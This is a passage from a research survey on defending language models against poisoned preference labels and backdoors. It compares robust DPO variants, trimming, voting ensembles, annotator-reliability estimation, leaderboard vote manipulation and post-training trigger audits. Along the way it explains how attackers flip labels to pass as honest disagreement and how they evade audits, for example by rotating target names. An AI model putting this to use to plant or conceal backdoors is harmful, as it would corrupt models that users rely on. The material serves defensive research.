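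A secret trigger makes poisoned labels harder to tolerate. Ordinary DPO gives poisoned pairs less weight as the model learns the backdoor. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every label, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the weight never falls below 0.125 and training keeps strengthening the backdoor. Conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ instead, which at the same $\varepsilon$ stops the reward gap between the two answers from growing beyond 2.20. But with $\beta = 0.1$, that gap still multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by more than three billion.

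Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. At its default setting, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. This helps when most labels on a subject are honest. But suppose seven of every ten labels on the poisoned subject favour the careless answer, and the model has learned to favour it 70 percent of the time. Each poisoned label then gets a weight of 0.7 and each honest one 0.3, so the seven labels for the careless answer carry 84 percent of the total weight. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO the influence of a flipped pair does not vanish, however strongly the model favours the answer that the flipped label rejects.

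### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues designed their defence for a deliberate attacker. It scores each pair by the size of the fixed gradient shift that a flip would cause in a log-linear model:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert$$

Poisoned labels do not change these scores. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It aims to limit the effect of any $K$ flips, without trying to identify the poisoned pairs.

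Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the $K$ highest-scoring pairs less weight. The pair ranked $r$ gets weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, and pairs below the cutoff keep a weight of 1. With the main experiment's values of $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, and the top $K$ together keep about 38 percent of their original weight.

Removing pairs changes what the model learns even if nobody has attacked the data. Yang and colleagues therefore split the difference from clean training into the bias that the defence adds and the attack that survives it. For Trim-K, the two parts of the gradient error are at most

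$$\text{bias} \le \frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} \le \frac{4\beta K}{N}, \qquad \text{surviving attack} \le \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming.

With 42,500 pairs, $K = 212$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bias is at most $4\times0.1\times212/42{,}500$, or 0.0020, which is 1 percent of the largest gradient a pair could have. If the developer sets $K$ to 30 percent of the data, the limit rises to 0.12, or 60 percent of the largest gradient.

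Suppose the 212 removed pairs all had the maximum score of 0.2 and the highest remaining score is 0.05. Without a defence, 212 flips could shift the gradient by up to 0.0010. Trimming reduces that to 0.00025 but could add a bias of up to 0.00125, so the guaranteed total is worse than with no defence. The same is true for any set of scores, because the bound on the bias is always at least as large as the shift from the worst attack on ordinary DPO. Trim-K can therefore improve on ordinary DPO only when the true bias is well below its bound, which requires the removed pairs to affect training in much the same way as the rest.

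A small gradient error can still change the final model a lot if the loss has little curvature, so Yang and colleagues also test versions with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This penalty increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

### How trimming did in tests

The main experiment tested the defences against the three attacks described earlier. Each attack flipped 30 percent of 160,000 labels from Stanford Human Preferences. The table gives each model's divergence from a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. Methods that needed a flip rate or $K$ were given the correct value.

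| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest shifts | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
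| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. Under targeted flips, it produced a model almost four times as far from the clean model as training with no defence did.

Trim-K did best against flips on the pairs with the largest shifts, because it removed every flipped pair. Against the targeted attack, it missed most of the flipped pairs, removed many unflipped ones and did worse than ordinary DPO. Adding the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and combining it with trimming reduced it to 0.118.

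WDPO and KLDPO, designed for changes in the population whose preferences the data represent, did slightly better still against the targeted attack. But their divergence was nearly as high on clean data as on poisoned data, so they seem to be stable mainly because they always learn something different from ordinary DPO.

Yang and colleagues also tested the defences against their smaller targeted attacks on three datasets. They measured divergence differently here, using two answers per prompt instead of 100, so these values are not comparable with those above.

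| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
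| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 5 percent poisoning, the penalized versions left the model about twice as far from the clean model as training with no defense did. They clearly beat ordinary DPO only at poisoning rates of 20 percent or more. Soft-Trim-K's results mostly fell between those for full trimming and no trimming.

These results offer little support for using the defence against an attacker who wants to pass for honest disagreement, because that attacker would flip far fewer than 20 percent of the labels. They don't show that the defence would fail either, since the attack tested had an unusually broad goal and the measure averages over ordinary prompts. A careless answer about one drug would barely change that average, so the measure would not show whether the defence had prevented it.

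The guarantee also requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, which a developer does not know. Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20 percent and varied the assumed $K$ from 0 to 32 percent of the data. The choice of $K$ made little difference when they used the penalty. On Stanford Human Preferences, Trim-K's divergence fell from 0.039 to 0.036 with the penalty and rose from 0.074 to 0.089 without it. They also tried choosing $K$ by comparing each model with the cleanly trained one on held-out pairs, but a developer under attack has no such model. Even with this comparison, only 15 of the 36 selected values were high enough for the guarantee to apply.

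Setting $K$ too high discards honest information. On clean data, trimming 30 percent of the pairs produced a divergence of 0.018, while soft trimming produced a divergence of 0.007. When Yang and colleagues compared penalized versions on clean data, removing the highest-scoring pairs did more harm than removing the same number at random. Evidently, the pairs whose answers differ most are more informative than average, and some are probably the clear-cut comparisons a developer would most want to keep.

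The proofs cover only log-linear models, and the most complex model in the tests was the tiny neural network mentioned earlier. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the divergence on that network was 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with trimming added. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. Nobody has tried Trim-K on a full language model.

### Voting among separately trained models

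A different approach offers guarantees for real language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts and trained a separate model on each with DPO. The 20 models generated each answer by voting on every token.

An altered pair can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. The leading token is therefore safe from any $k$ altered pairs if

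$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the vote counts of the two most popular tokens. A 16–4 vote is safe from five altered pairs and a unanimous vote from nine. It doesn't matter whether the poisoned labels look like honest disagreement, because the guarantee covers every possible change to those pairs.

However, the guarantee covers only nine altered pairs, which is less than 0.006 percent of the roughly 160,000 in Anthropic's full dataset. Guaranteeing a token against 212 altered pairs would require 425 models that all agree, each trained on fewer than 400 pairs.

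The guarantees also weaken quickly as an answer gets longer. Ghitu and Wicker tested three kinds of model with one to four billion parameters. Plain voting guaranteed the first token on 86 to 95 percent of prompts with one altered pair, but on only 10 to 46 percent with nine. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the nine-pair range to between 42 and 62 percent, but the guarantee still covered only about one token on average.

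They also calculated a weaker guarantee, that the attacker cannot force one particular harmful answer. With nine altered pairs, this guarantee held for the first token on 26 to 55 percent of prompts. It held on 93 to 99 percent when they spread the attacker's nine changes over 100 prompts at once. But the higher figure is an average over the prompts, and an attacker with a narrow goal may need to succeed on only a few.

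In a practical test, 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned with PoisonBench's attack for planting mentions of a target such as Tesla. Voting weakened the attack in all 24 comparisons. In the most vulnerable case, it reduced the rise in mentions from 48.9 to 5.7 percentage points. A poisoning rate of 10 percent is far higher than the guarantee covers, and random splitting would leave about 10 percent of the pairs in every part poisoned.

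The result may not be due to the voting. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained each of the 20 models for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. Each of the 20 therefore saw a twentieth as many poisoned pairs. That alone could explain the result if the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data. A single model trained on one part of the data for 250 steps would have been a more informative comparison.

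Voting also takes a lot of computation. All 20 models must run for every token, and they must finish voting on one token before starting the next. Training each model on so little data may also reduce quality. Ghitu and Wicker found that later parts of the answers were sometimes more stable because the models had defaulted to stock refusals.

These guarantees cover an attacker who alters a fixed dataset. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts, as a persistent user of a chatbot might. They assume that each new piece of feedback has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, and calculate the most damage any strategy could do in the long run. A developer can then balance this worst case against ordinary performance by adjusting settings such as the amount of random noise added during training. So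 far the method gives practical bounds only for simple tasks, such as estimating an average or training a linear classifier.

### The cost to minority opinions

A rare honest opinion and a small attack can produce exactly the same labels, so a defence that gives unusual labels less weight will also give less weight to honest annotators with rare opinions. Suppose 30 percent of honest annotators prefer religious to secular comfort in an answer to someone grieving. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ trains the model as if only 25 percent did. The share falls to 17 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the value used in the attack tests above. Conservative DPO instead raises it to 34 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

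Defences that estimate annotators' reliability could do broader harm. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and how reliable each annotator is, then weights the labels accordingly. An annotator who often disagrees with the majority on moral or political subjects could look unreliable. Their labels would then count for less on every subject, including subjects they know better than the other annotators do.

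Trim-K removes the pairs whose answers differ most, regardless of which answer the label favours, so it does not single out the minority side of a pair. But an answer based on religious faith may differ greatly from a secular one, and if such pairs are removed, the model would learn less about what either group wants.

None of these experiments measured the harm to minorities. *TPO* (2026) came close, since it combines protection against flipped labels with separate protection for the groups that a model serves worst. But the researchers switched off the group protection when they tested the method on poisoned labels, so the results don't show whether the two work together.

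Protecting minority opinions can hinder an attacker when poisoned labels form the majority on a subject. The honest annotators are then the dissenters, and a method that discounts dissent discounts their labels. KLDPO gives more weight to labels that the model fits badly, while Dr. DPO gives them less, and in the targeted attack KLDPO ended up about ten times closer to the clean model. When poisoned labels are still in the minority, giving dissent more weight would help the attacker.

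## What can be checked when labels are collected and after training?

Rules for collecting labels can make poisoning slower, more expensive and easier to trace, but an annotator who is dishonest about only one subject can follow nearly all of them. Audits of the finished model can recover some secret triggers and planted phrases. They work least well when the model's answers have become only slightly more careless on one subject, which is the most likely result of flipped labels that pass for honest disagreement.

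### Rules for collecting labels

| Rule | Attacker it hinders | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people write and label each prompt | An annotator who plants a trigger and then rewards the harmful answer | Passing work between people | Rando and Tramèr suggest it but did not test it |
| Several labels per pair | A lone annotator who flips labels | Paying for each pair more than once | Majorities of three agreed better with OpenAI's researchers, but the errors were honest |
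| Hidden test questions | A careless annotator, or one who flips labels on every subject | Paying for labels that add no new data | Attention checks catch careless work |
| Limits on each annotator or account | Anyone with few accounts | Hiring and training more people | Simulated attacks on leaderboards |
| Records of where each label came from | Anyone whose flips cluster in one account or vendor | Storage, and users' privacy | Arithmetic on auditing groups of labels |

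Having different people write the prompts and label the responses works well against a secret trigger word. If one annotator in a hundred is corrupt and the developer assigns prompts at random, about 99 of every 100 prompts containing the word go to honest annotators, whose labels train the model to refuse even when the word is present. The rule does nothing against an annotator who waits for prompts on a subject that real users already ask about and mislabels those.

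The benefit of extra labels depends on who supplies them. Suppose honest annotators mislabel 13 percent of pairs and the developer takes the majority of three labels. If an attacker flips one of the three, the majority is wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when all three labels are honest, so each flip adds about 0.20 wrong results on average. With a single label per pair, each flip would add 0.87. On a near-tie, where honest annotators split evenly, each flip adds 0.25 with three labels and 0.50 with one.

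Taking the majority of three labels per pair is a clear improvement if the developer hires other people for the extra work. But if the same workforce labels three times as much, the attacker can flip three times as many labels. The total damage then falls by only about a third on ordinary pairs, and it rises by half on near-ties. Extra labels are therefore more useful for showing which annotators disagree with each other than for outvoting an attacker. At Lambert's estimate of at least a dollar per human label, two more labels on each of 42,500 pairs would cost at least $85,000. Adding them to only a tenth of the pairs, shared among annotators, would cost at least $8,500 and still allow comparisons between annotators.

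Hidden test questions are pairs with known answers that the developer mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. If 1 percent of the pairs concern the subject the attacker targets and the tests follow the same mix, an annotator who answers 50 test questions has only a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one on that subject, and one wrong answer would prove little. Test questions also need clear answers, so they cannot cover the near-ties where a careful attacker would flip labels.

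A limit on each annotator's total output does little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred flips. A limit per subject is stricter. If nobody may label more than ten pairs on one subject, flipping 212 pairs on that subject takes at least 22 corrupt annotators. But the developer has to sort the pairs by subject first, and may lose the benefit of specialists.

Records of each label's origin let a developer compare annotators and, after discovering an attack, remove all of one person's work, though they don't prevent attacks by themselves. The records can identify each person by a random code, so the training team does not need names. They are less useful against a dataset supplier, who could alter them along with the labels. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code.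 A team that uses other people's data and models therefore needs records of origin for both. The *Best-of-Venom* experiments suggest that taking fine-tuning data and preference data from separate sources may also help.

### Estimating who is reliable

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each person's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patient. It assumes that every pair has one true label, and that each annotator $j$ has fixed probabilities $\pi^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ of giving label $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. The estimation takes four steps:

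1. Guess the true label of every pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error probabilities by comparing their labels with these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $p_A$ is the share of pairs whose true label is A, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave pair $i$, then

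$$P(\text{truth}_i = A \mid \text{labels}) \ \propto\ p_A \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{A,\,\ell_{ij}}$$

Suppose A and B are equally common. One annotator, who is right 90 percent of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are each right 60 percent of the time, choose B. The odds in favour of A are $(0.9/0.1)\times(0.4/0.6)^2$, or 4 to 1, so the method picks A.

An attacker can mislabel one subject and still have ordinary overall accuracy. Suppose honest annotators are right 87 percent of the time, and an attacker labels 1,000 pairs, 20 of them on the target subject. If the attacker always wrongly picks the careless answer on those 20 and is as accurate as honest annotators on the rest, the attacker's overall accuracy is 85.3 percent. The standard error on 1,000 labels is 1.1 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. An attacker who was right on 88.8 percent of the other pairs would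 match the honest average.

The problem is worse if the attacker labels other subjects with unusual care. If the attacker is right 95 percent of the time on those subjects, the method estimates an overall accuracy of about 93 percent and gives each of the attacker's labels odds of nearly 14 to 1 of being correct. Two honest colleagues who are each right 75 percent of the time have combined odds of only 9 to 1, so the attacker would outvote both of them on the one subject where the attacker is lying.

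The developer can address this by estimating each annotator's reliability separately for each subject. Twenty labels per annotator would be plenty in this example, because an honest annotator would get about 3 wrong and the attacker about 17. The developer still has to choose the right subject and have several labels on each pair in it. If corrupt annotators outnumber honest ones there, the method will rate the honest ones as unreliable. Like *RE-PO*, it can also give a low rating to an honest annotator who holds a rare opinion.

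### Dishonest voters on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are a better place to test methods for catching dishonest voters, because researchers have large logs of real votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use.

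*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attack on about 1.7 million of these votes. The attacker votes for or against a target model only after recognising one of its answers. A simple classifier that counted the words in each answer could identify the model with more than 95 percent accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Dishonest votes needed | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
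|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The 3,127 votes are about 0.2 percent of the log, but they equal 6.6 percent of the votes the promoted model already had. As with flipped labels on a rare subject, the overall poisoning rate understates the attack's size relative to the data it targets.

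The attacker also had to submit far more prompts than votes, because the site chooses the two models at random. Defenders can limit these submissions. Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all for training the classifier. Requiring a login and limiting each account's activity would force the attacker to acquire many accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would need its own classifier at about $2.20, and moving from fifth place to first would cost roughly $450,000. Rejecting repeated prompts works poorly for preference data, where an attacker can read the two answers and needs no classifier.

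The researchers then tried to identify dishonest voters by calculating how likely an honest user would be to make each voter's choices. They flagged anyone whose choices were less probable than 99 percent of simulated honest records. The test caught attackers who always backed the target and otherwise voted at random. It was easily evaded by attackers who copied the public ranking whenever the target was absent, which resembles the behavior of an annotator who is honest on every subject but one.

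Publishing slightly wrong scores worked better, because attackers who copied the scores also copied the errors, which made the attackers detectable. Larger errors caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. This method would not catch someone who read the answers and voted honestly on all the other models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* acknowledges that a rich attacker could hire people to do that, and measures the defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

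*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports a small live test in which a program sent 100 queries to Chatbot Arena on October 13, 2024, and got past both of the site's bot checks. In a separate simulation on 55,000 recorded votes, rankings changed substantially when 10 percent of the votes were dishonest. The site compared each user's ratings with past patterns but identified users by internet address, which people can change. Chatbot Arena's developers said in the 2025 study that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

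### A contest to recover triggers

Once a model is trained, an auditor can look for the backdoor. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the universal jailbreak backdoor. The organisers trained five LLaMA-2 7B models with RLHF, each with its own secret trigger, and poisoned 25 percent of the preference pairs. Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions and scored the answers with a clean reward model. An entry's score was the sum of the five average rewards, and the lowest score won.

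| String added to the questions | Score |
|---|---|
| The real triggers | −37.7 |
| Best entry | −33.4 |
| Second | −29.7 |
| Third | −20.4 |
| None | +12.0 |

The best entry scored 91 on a scale where adding no trigger scores 0 and the real triggers score 100. Five of the 12 entries scored above zero, and one scored slightly below. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final character.

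The top two teams compared the five models with one another. Each model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens in a model's trigger appear unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings should differ most from those in the other models. For four of the models, the comparison narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. A real auditor would rarely have several copies of a model that differ only in their poison, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The third-placed team searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing models. It came 65 percent of the way but failed on one of the models.

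The entrants also knew that every model had a trigger, where to put it and what harm it caused. A real auditor would have to rule out false alarms. On one model, random strings that were not the trigger lowered the average reward from 2.78 to −0.50. The poisoning rate was also five times what the original attack needed, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to find.

### Audits that assume less

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It prompts the suspect model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat memorised pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner then tests fragments of this text. A fragment is likely to be a trigger if it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answers much less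 varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20 percent would still raise no alarms on them about one time in 18. Microsoft says backdoors with varied outputs are harder to reconstruct, and it recommends using the scanner alongside a secure training pipeline, adversarial testing and monitoring after release.

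It may also be hard to get a model to reproduce poison it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete scanner.

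An attack without a trigger string calls for a different search. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audit models that insert planted content, such as the name of an animal, whenever they perform one particular task. The poison consisted of 10 to 50 written examples added to 1,000 clean ones. The audit compares the suspect model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning, on 141 possible tasks. It measures how much their predictions for the next token differ:

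$$D = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $D$ is zero when the models agree and reaches $\log 2$ when they have no likely tokens in common. The audit keeps the three tasks with the highest average $D$ and, for each task, samples 90 answers from the suspect model and 90 from the base model. It flags the suspect model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of its answers and none of the base model's.

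The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and it flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60 percent of the time, it identified the right task for 45. Sun and colleagues had to narrow the list of tasks, because searching all 141 for repeated phrases flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Ordinary fine-tuning also introduces new phrases. They also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none.

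| Audit | Needs the training data? | Needs another model to compare? | Needs a guess at the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two contest entries | No | Yes, copies with different triggers | Yes, harmful answers |
| Third contest entry | No | No, but it used harmful answers from another poisoned model | Yes, harmful answers |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | No, but it needs the model's weights | No, but it assumes a trigger string |
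| *Localize-and-Detect* | No | Yes, the base model | A list of tasks that includes the target |

The list of tasks seriously limits the audit. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An attacker can also vary the wording. One attack rotated among five names for its target, so no single name appeared often enough to raise an alarm, and it still succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

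Flipped preference labels may leave even less for an audit to find, because they can make a model choose the more casual of two medical answers without adding any phrase that the base model never uses. In a mild version of this problem, where the planted word was one that the base model already used for the task, the audit missed two of three successful attacks.

A developer who suspects this kind of poisoning could compare the finished model with its reference policy on many subjects, and ask trusted people whether the answers have become worse. The developer already has both models, and the comparison doesn't require a trigger or a repeated phrase. But it does require questions on the right subject and enough answers to distinguish a small change from chance. Any bad answer it found would give data attribution an example to start from.
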